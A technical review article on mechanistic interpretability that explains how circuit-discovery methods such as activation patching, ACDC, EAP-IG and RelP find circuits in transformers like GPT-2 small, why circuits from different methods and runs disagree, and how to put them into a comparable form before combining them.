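# Combining circuits found by different interpretability methods into one claim

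## What a circuit is and how the main methods find one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A circuit is a small part of the network that supposedly carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers traced the first circuits by hand. Since 2023 they have increasingly used algorithms to find them, and these often return different circuits for the same network and behaviour. To draw one conclusion from several circuits, a researcher has to decide which parts to keep, including whether to keep a part that only one method finds. Evolutionary biologists have long had a similar problem, because different genes can yield different family trees for the same species. Their rules for merging trees give a starting point for merging circuits.

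### The computation graph of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, predicts the next word of a text. Each of its layers holds several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP block, a small conventional neural network that processes each position separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel through which these components communicate. Every head and every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it. Because the outputs are added together, the contribution of a head in the first layer is still available in the last, so each component has a direct connection to every later one.

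The computation graph represents this arrangement. Its nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the first node's output can be part of the second's input.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it remains the standard example because so many circuit studies have used it. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in it. The 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks and the initial encoding of the text make 157 possible senders. Each head has separate inputs for the query and the key, which determine where in the text it attends, and for the value, which determines what it carries over. An earlier node therefore has three edges to each later head. That gives 31,320 edges into heads, plus 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into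 the output.

Other graphs of the same model have different numbers of edges, so an edge count means little unless we know which graph it refers to. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a graph with 2,041 edges, in which all the heads in a layer share a single input. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate copy at each position in the text, which raises the average to about 593,000 edges on one set of prompts.

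A circuit is a subset of the edges. (Some studies select nodes instead, and the edges between the selected nodes come along with them.) To see what a given subset can do, researchers need a second version of the input that lacks the feature of interest. They then feed the model the normal input, but let only the selected edges carry normal activations, the numbers that the components compute. All other edges carry the activations from the altered input. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node v as a sum over its incoming edges:

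input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

Here i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, z is the sender's output in the current pass through the model, and z′ is its output on the altered input. With every i at 1, this is the ordinary model on the normal input, and with every i at 0, it is the model on the altered input. There are 2 to the power of 32,491 possible circuits, which is too many to try, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying them all.

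### One patching experiment, in both directions

The best-studied behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task and traced by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads for it in GPT-2 small. They measured performance by the logit difference, the raw score the model assigns to the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

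Activation patching, the basic experiment, needs an altered sentence. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, which gives "When John and Mary went to the shop, Sally gave a drink to". Neither John nor Mary is then the obvious answer, and the logit difference drops to roughly zero.

In noising, the researcher first runs the model on the altered sentence and stores every component's output. The researcher then runs the model on the normal sentence, but replaces one head's output with the stored one and lets the later layers compute from that. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the head's normal output contributed about one point, and the behaviour partly depended on it.

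Denoising swaps the roles of the two sentences. The researcher stores the outputs from the normal sentence, runs the model on the altered one, and replaces the chosen head's output with the stored one. The logit difference starts near zero. If it rises to 0.7, that head has restored 0.7 out of 3.5, or 20 percent. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this scale, where 0 is the altered sentence and 1 is full recovery.

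Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Neither result implies the other, since each direction misses some structures that the other can find. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often report a patching result as "these components are the mechanism", although other components might have done just as well. It recommends testing in both directions as one practical step towards closing the gap between result and claim.

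On the real task, Wang and colleagues used noising with sentences full of unrelated names, and patched only each head's direct path to the output. Patching three heads caused a large drop: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, in the usual notation of layer and head. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so they are called "name movers". Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, caused a rise, because they normally make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time, using an altered sentence with "Mary" in place of the second "John". By logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers, but three of the four heads that steer the name movers away from "John". The two studies also used different altered sentences and patched different paths, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the direction of patching alone.

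Those choices affect what patching finds, because it reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. It misses whatever the model does identically for both, such as recognising that a name should come next.

### The families of method

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately takes 32,491 passes through the model for each prompt, and larger models have far more edges. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the automatic methods into greedy search, linear estimation and differentiable masks, and note that most existing work relies on noising.

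ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) is the original greedy method, introduced by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's activation with the one from the altered input, and measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently and runs the next test on the reduced graph. Each decision depends on the earlier ones, and in one of the paper's cases the order of visiting edges changed the result. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with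 a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. The method takes a lot of computing time. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

Gradient methods replace the experiment with an estimate. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores an edge from u to v as

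score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where z′ − z is the change in u's output between the normal and the altered input, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at v's input, meaning how steeply the model's error would respond to a small change there. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once.

The estimate can be misleading because it uses the slope at only one point. In an invented example, an edge's activation is 2 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one, and the loss falls by one unit as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Altering the edge raises the loss by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the slope over several blends of the two inputs, five by default. If the activation changes in proportion to the blend, the five slopes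 in the example are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8, much closer to the true value of 1. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the same product but replaces the gradient with another signal. Li and Subramani describe this signal as a share of the output that each layer passes back to the one before it without gain or loss. Computing it takes a single backward pass.

Learned-mask methods, of which Edge Pruning and DiscoGP are the best known, turn the search into a training problem. Each edge gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its normal activation gets through. Training adjusts all the numbers together, rewarding predictions close to the whole model's and penalising every edge that stays open. At the end, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1. The appeal of these methods is that they select edges jointly, whereas EAP estimates the effect of altering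 each edge on its own.

A single head or MLP block usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so some researchers build circuits from finer units, such as learned features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A transcoder uses such a dictionary to reproduce what an MLP block does to its input. Researchers can then score features much as they would score heads, and keep the high-scoring ones. They can also use individual MLP neurons, which require no auxiliary network. The five models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies RelP at both levels and treats heads and blocks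 as a separate, coarser setting.

Whether a method returns a set or scores matters when combining circuits. ACDC returns a set of edges. EAP, EAP-IG and RelP return a score for every edge or node, and the user must then choose a cut-off. Learned masks give a set after their values are rounded, though the unrounded values can serve as scores. Feature circuits usually start as scores too.

The method used to select a circuit from the scores can substantially affect the result. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) notes that different thresholds on the same scores give different circuits. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits by adding edges through a greedy search than by taking the highest-scoring edges. They also discarded any node left without inputs or outputs, which on a grammar task left the 200-edge circuit from EAP's scores empty.

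### Measuring a circuit and comparing two

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. A common version subtracts the score with every edge altered from both the circuit's score and the whole model's, then divides the first result by the second. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the whole model, 0 with every edge altered and 2.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The value can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer may outperform the whole model. This is a fault if the aim is to explain how the model works. Wang and colleagues compared logit differences directly, and the circuit they found by hand reached 87 percent of the model's.

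A circuit's size is the share of the graph's edges it contains. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1 to 2 percent of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 325 to 650, with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything that contributes to the behavior. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because if a model has two parallel routes to the same answer, either one alone is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same parts are removed from both, whichever parts are chosen. Their own circuit failed the hardest version of this test. For some choices of parts, the circuit's logit difference and the model's differed by as much as 3.09, when the original logit difference was only 3.56.

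Nobody can check every choice of parts, so Chen and colleagues, among others, use a test that needs less computation. They remove the circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. If accuracy drops only from 95 to 60 percent, much of the mechanism lies outside the circuit. But an incomplete circuit can pass this test, because removing a single necessary part stops the behaviour even if the circuit omits all the other necessary parts.

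The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges found in either. Two circuits of 400 edges with 200 in common score 200 / 600, or 0.33, although each contains half of the other's edges. A 100-edge circuit contained in a 400-edge one scores 0.25, so a low score can reflect a difference in size rather than a conflict. The index also depends on whether it counts nodes or edges. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks, the overlap was at least 0.25 for nodes but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges.

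Node overlap also isn't enough to tell whether two circuits work alike. The circuits for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

All these tests require the researcher to alter everything outside the circuit, but "outside" can be defined in two ways. Edge-level evaluation leaves only the selected edges unaltered, while source-level evaluation leaves all of a node's outgoing edges unaltered if the circuit includes any of them. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so if a circuit includes just one of them, source-level evaluation leaves the other 408 unaltered too.

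Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect in five Pythia models, on a task of copying a token from earlier in the text. They took the edges common to the circuits from all five of their input conditions and evaluated them at edge level and at source level. At edge level, accuracy with these edges alone ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. At source level, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The gap between the two was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. By their account, most circuit studies evaluate whole components or source nodes, so a published faithfulness figure may describe a much larger circuit than the one in the diagram.

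### How the methods now compare

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare the methods under the same conditions. It covers four tasks on four public language models, with fixed altered inputs. So that results don't depend on a single cut-off, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and reports the average distance from 1, which is perfect faithfulness. The best possible score is therefore 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

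EAP-IG did best on average. On IOI it scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.02 in Qwen-2.5 (half a billion parameters). Patching every edge individually, which EAP-IG approximates, scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the Qwen-2.5 score was worse because individual patching is slow and so used fewer examples, and because testing edges one at a time reveals little about the effect of altering many together. A learned-mask method was competitive but needed more memory.

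The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so the scores can be checked against the true edges. The measure here is the probability that a true edge outranks a false one. The best variant of EAP-IG reached 0.81. The variant that scored highest on faithfulness reached 0.71, behind plain EAP at 0.73, so the most faithful method is evidently not always the best at recovering the right edges.

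*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent gains on the leaderboard from averaging the scores of several methods and from selecting edges from the scores more carefully.

The benchmark's main comparison omits ACDC, but ACDC clearly outperformed EAP-IG in the only direct comparison in these studies. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of edges and evaluated the circuits at edge level. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2 to 15 percent. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to recover even half. The researchers attribute this to ranking edges independently, which can fill a circuit with high-scoring edges that do not connect.

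## How far the circuits disagree, and why

Two circuits for the same behaviour may differ because the runs used different prompts or cut-offs, because one method cannot detect part of the mechanism, or because the model performs the task in more than one way. The reason matters because averaging several runs reduces noise but can also remove a real mechanism that only one run found.

### Two methods on the same prompts

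Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP on five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge parts of a set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every head and MLP block and kept the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

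Changing the method altered component circuits more than changing the task did. Circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, while EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56.

The methods score components differently even before anyone applies a cut-off. The rank correlation between their component scores on the same example averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The methods also favour different kinds of component. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the EAP-IG circuits, while attention heads make up between 38 and 81 percent of the RelP circuits, depending on the task.

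The high overlap between tasks is partly due to components that every task needs. In one Llama model, the six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points.

Li and Subramani also varied the share of examples in which a component must appear to be included in the task circuit, and measured how much of each example's circuit the task circuit covered. With EAP-IG and a threshold of 50 percent, median coverage was 88.6 percent for components. Mean coverage was 60.8 percent at a threshold of 85 percent, and 38.5 percent when a component had to appear in every example. For neurons, median coverage was 3.9 percent at the 50 percent threshold, and coverage was practically zero at 85 percent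 and above. So even with a single method and a single task, keeping only the components that appear in every example discards most of a typical example's circuit.

### The overlap to expect by chance

To tell whether 0.23 is low, we need to know how much two random circuits would overlap. Suppose that one circuit has *a* parts and the other has *b*, both drawn at random from a graph with *N* parts. Each part of the first circuit has a probability of b/N of being in the second, so the expected number of shared parts is ab/N. The expected Jaccard index is then approximately

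(ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

Two random 400-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, would share about 5 edges and have a Jaccard index of 0.006. Llama-3.2-3B, which is closer to Li and Subramani's case, has 700 heads and blocks, and each method's IOI circuit contains about 60 of them. Two random circuits of that size would share 60 × 60 / 700, or about 5 components, and have an index of 0.045. The measured values in the two Llama models range from 0.15 to 0.45 across tasks, three to ten times the chance index.

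By the same standard, the neuron circuits agree better than the component circuits, even though their overlap index is lower. In Gemma 2 2B, both methods' neuron circuits average roughly 2,200 of 239,616 neurons. Two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005, and the observed average of 0.16 is about thirty times that.

The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to be chosen, which can make the baseline far too low. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. Its EAP-IG circuit for addition contains about 24 components, all of them MLP blocks, and its circuit for IOI contains about 22, of which 21 are MLP blocks. The formula gives an expected index of 0.05. If we instead fix the number of MLP blocks in each circuit and randomise only which blocks they are, the expected number of shared blocks is 24 × 21 / 26, or 19.4, and the expected index is 0.73.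 The measured overlaps between tasks in the Gemma models range from 0.62 to 1.00, so much of that agreement may reflect EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks.

Simulation therefore gives a better baseline. The researcher draws perhaps 1,000 pairs of random circuits that match the real ones in size, in their mix of heads and blocks, and preferably in their distribution over layers. The researcher then reports the observed index alongside the range of simulated values.

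### Three sources of instability

A single method can also produce circuits that disagree. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate and measures how much it varies. The paper tests EAP and several variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with IOI, subject-verb agreement, and year completion ("Greater-Than") as the tasks. It traces the instability to three steps that most discovery methods share.

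The process starts by scoring each edge on each input. Méloux and colleagues used patching to calculate the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. So the approximation adds noise, but an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt even without it.

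The next step averages the scores over a finite dataset. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean, enough to reorder edges with similar scores. To measure the effect on circuits, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn from the original examples with replacement. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for fresh datasets from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample omits about 37 percent of the original examples on average, so the lower index may be partly due to having fewer distinct prompts.

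Finally, the selection rule that turns the averages into a circuit can magnify small changes. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge whose average falls from 0.101 to 0.099 disappears from the circuit. Edges near the cut-off can therefore appear in one run and not in another, while the strongest edges remain.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached that level, with an average of 1.00. In their comparison of settings, most versions of that circuit consist of a single edge.

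Varying several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Together they used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, so the edges clearly were not selected at random. But no edge appeared in every circuit. The most common one appeared in 91.5 percent of them, and 42 edges appeared in more than half.

Some of the low overlaps in this study are between poor circuits, so they are weak evidence about the model's mechanism. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 percent of inputs under every combination of settings.

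### A published conflict over one small network

Researchers can also agree on which parts matter but disagree about what those parts compute. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly right.

The behaviour is composing two elements of a finite group. In the main example, the group is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. A network with one hidden layer receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

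*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concludes that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the answer that matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead proposes that the neurons sort reorderings into subsets, such as all those that move the second object to fifth place. Each neuron helps establish whether the answer belongs to a particular subset, and together the neurons narrow down the answer.

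Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the matrix and subset accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both earlier papers had correctly described properties of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain the multiplication itself, and the subset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would not work. In the combined account, the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, which produces both properties the earlier papers had observed.

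Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and tested each account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without checking every input. They could never prove a minimum above zero with the subset account. The combined account gave a minimum of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. In many of the networks where it gave zero, the researchers could identify where the network departed from their explanation.

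Causal experiments had not settled the matter. Wu and colleagues repeated the subset paper's interventions on a network that could not have been using the subset algorithm, and the results were still in the same direction. Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest, more simply, that both explanations were incomplete. Voting on which neurons to keep would not have resolved the conflict, because the papers gave different accounts of what the neurons were doing.

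### Four causes and a test for each

When two circuits disagree, it makes sense to measure sampling noise first, because the other tests use it as a baseline. The researcher reruns each method several times with the same settings, on fresh samples of prompts. Suppose EAP-IG's circuits overlap with one another at 0.60, and RelP's at 0.55. If an EAP-IG circuit and a RelP circuit overlap at 0.52, noise accounts for nearly all the disagreement, but if they overlap at 0.15, something else must also be involved.

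Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC circuits overlapped slightly more when the inputs came from the same frequency band than when they came from different ones. But the gap was only 0.51 to 1.56 times the standard deviation between draws, comparable to the variation from running ACDC twice on the same data. Further tests showed that the circuits worked alike despite their structural differences.

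To find out whether settings are responsible, the researcher changes one at a time and keeps the data fixed. The settings include the altered input, the performance measure, the way of averaging scores and the circuit size. Méloux and colleagues found that settings had a large effect for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model. They made a 28-edge reference circuit by replacing activations with averages and adding up each edge's scores across inputs. When they used activations from the altered input instead, the overlap with the reference circuit was 0.571. When they also took the median of the scores rather than the sum, the overlap fell to 0.086, or 3 shared edges out of 35. All three circuits differed from the full model's answers on 19 or 20 percent of inputs, so this measure gives no reason to prefer one of them. Settings can interact, so the researcher should also test a few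 combinations.

A method that cannot detect a structure will miss it on every rerun, so testing for a blind spot means keeping the method and switching the direction of patching. If two heads both supply the right answer and either one is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still supplies it. A method that noises one part at a time therefore misses both heads, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising one alone restores nothing. Edges that appear in only one direction point to a blind spot if the difference exceeds the variation between reruns.

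The two methods Li and Subramani compare also differ in direction. Their version of RelP takes its gradient on the altered input, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages gradients along the path between the two inputs. Some of the gap between the circuits may therefore come from this difference in direction.

Switching direction doesn't reveal every effect that RelP misses, because in both directions RelP treats each head's attention pattern as fixed when it calculates its scores. The scores therefore leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend, which is how some heads in the IOI circuit steer the name movers away from the wrong name. To check for missed effects of this kind, the researcher can patch the disputed edges individually and let the attention patterns change.

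The remaining possibility is that the model uses several real mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested for this by evaluating each circuit on another circuit's inputs. They created 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the syntax of a sentence or the number of people in it, and found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models. A circuit failed to transfer to another variant if it was less faithful there than that variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin, estimated by bootstrap resampling.

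Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The 7 failures are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. When transfer works only one way, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one box. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own inputs, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

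The Jaccard index would have been a poor substitute for this test. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way.

A circuit with high faithfulness can still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts and box prompts in equal numbers and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as that of circuits found separately for each task. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits, so it apparently merged two mechanisms.

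If two methods used the same prompts, the researcher has no second set of inputs on which to test the circuits, but can divide the prompts into groups and measure both circuits' faithfulness on each group. If one circuit works only on the first group and the other only on the second, the methods have probably found different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues form these groups automatically by clustering prompts with similar edge scores.

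IOI seems to need separate circuits for different kinds of prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits form distinct clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depend mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia on smaller changes in wording. Heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters. Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads but identify the name in different ways, and comparing only their nodes would miss this difference.

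### Why several circuits can meet the same criteria

Even a perfect search might not return a unique circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation can meet the criteria for a good one. They examined networks small enough to check every circuit above a certain sparsity, and for one network they checked circuits of every size. That network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways.

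Redundancy is one reason circuits can disagree. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the next layer needs only one of them. A circuit with the first neuron, a circuit with the second and a circuit with both will all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. With three such pairs in a row, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 perfect circuits. More data cannot reduce that number, because all 27 produce the same output on every input.

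The median number of explanations, meaning combinations of a circuit and an interpretation, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic functions at once, perhaps because it then had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

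These counts probably include many circuits that differ only by an edge that does nothing, and it is impossible to enumerate every circuit in a language model. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome (2026)* reports a similar pattern in language models, where ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning each find several good circuits for the same task with very little overlap.

Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, including a causal justification for whatever the circuit leaves out. Such a criterion would help in the example of the duplicate neurons. Removing only one neuron leaves the behaviour intact, but removing both stops it, which shows that a circuit with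 just one of them is incomplete.

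## Putting the circuits into a comparable form

Some circuits differ only in how the results were recorded. Two runs can find the same edge and still appear to disagree because one lists it separately for every position in the text and the other lists it once. It makes sense to remove these differences first, since any rule for combining circuits depends on knowing whether two runs contain the same edge. Individual studies already use most of the steps described here, but using them together in this order is a proposal, not established practice.

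The runs must also concern the same behaviour. Mueller and colleagues point out that the altered input partly defines the task, so runs with different altered inputs may answer slightly different questions. The wording of the prompts can matter just as much. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap. If some runs use one group of templates and some use the other, the researcher should combine each set separately. Otherwise, an edge that matters for only one group will look as if the other runs missed it.

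### One graph for every run

Before comparing the circuits, the researcher converts them all to a common graph. Otherwise, the same connection can count as several different edges, and the runs will seem to disagree about all of them. The common graph is usually the coarsest one in use, because converting a circuit to a finer graph requires guessing which input or position each merged edge involved. Converting to a coarser graph is easy. If a run has separate edges to a head's query, key and value inputs, the researcher merges the three into one edge, which is present if any of the three was. Token positions can be merged in the same way.

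*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade text. It compares circuits by both edges and components, ignoring token positions. With 200 edges per circuit, the circuits for any two grading tasks in Gemma-3-12B share at least about half of their components. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, the circuits overlap less in their edges but still use largely the same components. Agreement can therefore look better on a coarser graph, so both levels are worth reporting.

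Runs that select nodes are harder to combine with runs that select edges. When Mueller and colleagues measure a circuit's size, they count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and one dimension of its output as the corresponding fraction of those edges. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small counts as 409 edges, and one of the 768 dimensions of its output as about half an edge. This is reasonable for measuring size but not for voting, because a single selected head would add 409 votes for edges that the run never tested individually. Converting the edge circuits to nodes is safer for voting, although it discards the information about which nodes are connected.

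Merging scores needs more care than merging edge lists because scores can cancel. If an edge scores 0.4 at one position and −0.4 at another, the sum is zero and the edge disappears. Bayat Makou and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that summing an edge's importance over positions leads to both missed edges and false ones. Keeping the score with the largest absolute value avoids the cancellation.

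### Circuits of similar size

A larger circuit contributes more votes, so the circuits from different runs should have roughly equal numbers of edges. Circuits matched by faithfulness instead can differ greatly in size. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), an IOI circuit that omits 98.8 percent of the edges is as faithful as an ACDC circuit that omits 96.8 percent, which has over 2.65 times as many edges. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.38.

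Chen and colleagues show how unequal circuit sizes can distort a comparison. They find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then classify each edge by whether it appears in one or both. They take an edge found only by noising to belong to a group whose members are all necessary, an edge found only by denoising to belong to a group of alternatives, and an edge found by both to contribute independently. For IOI, they fixed the noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Many independent edges were misclassified as necessary members of a group when the denoising circuit was much too small, and as alternatives when it was much too large. The errors were acceptable when the two circuits had about the same number of edges.

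The researcher should usually match the other circuits to the size of ACDC's, because ACDC has no setting for the number of edges. Moving one step along the grid of thresholds that Bayat Makou and colleagues used changed the size of its circuit by a factor of about two to three. For methods that return scores, the researcher can take as many edges as ACDC kept. Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off. Bayat Makou and colleagues used sizes from a tenth to five times that of ACDC's circuit. The researcher should also record each circuit's faithfulness at the chosen size.

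Selection rules can undo the matching. Wu, Tonin and Cevher choose a target number of edges and then remove any that lead nowhere or come from nowhere. They found that the final number is usually close to the target, but the 200-edge circuit described earlier ended up empty. Researchers should therefore use the same rule for every run. They should also keep the list of edges from before the removal, so that they can tell which edges the method never selected and which were removed because a neighbouring edge was missing.

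### Scores and signs

Edge lists are enough for counting votes, but averaging requires scores on a common scale, which raw scores rarely share. GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, whereas a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. An edge responsible for a fifth of the behaviour might score 0.7 by logit difference and 0.15 by probability difference, so a plain average would mostly reflect the logit-difference run.

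Some runs have no usable scores. The software that Bayat Makou and colleagues used assigns infinity to every edge that ACDC keeps and a fixed value to every edge it removes. They had to use scores from EAP-IG to rank ACDC's edges, which makes the ranking depend on a second method. An alternative is to run ACDC at several thresholds and score each edge by the highest threshold it survives. Published circuits often lack scores too, which Hanna and colleagues would like to change.

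Replacing scores with ranks solves the problem of units. Wu, Tonin and Cevher sort all the edges in the model by absolute score and use each edge's place in the list. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* instead ranks edges within each layer by their EAP-IG scores and rescales the ranks to run from 0 to 1. To give Edge Pruning a good starting point, it uses these ranks to set how likely each edge is to be kept when training begins.

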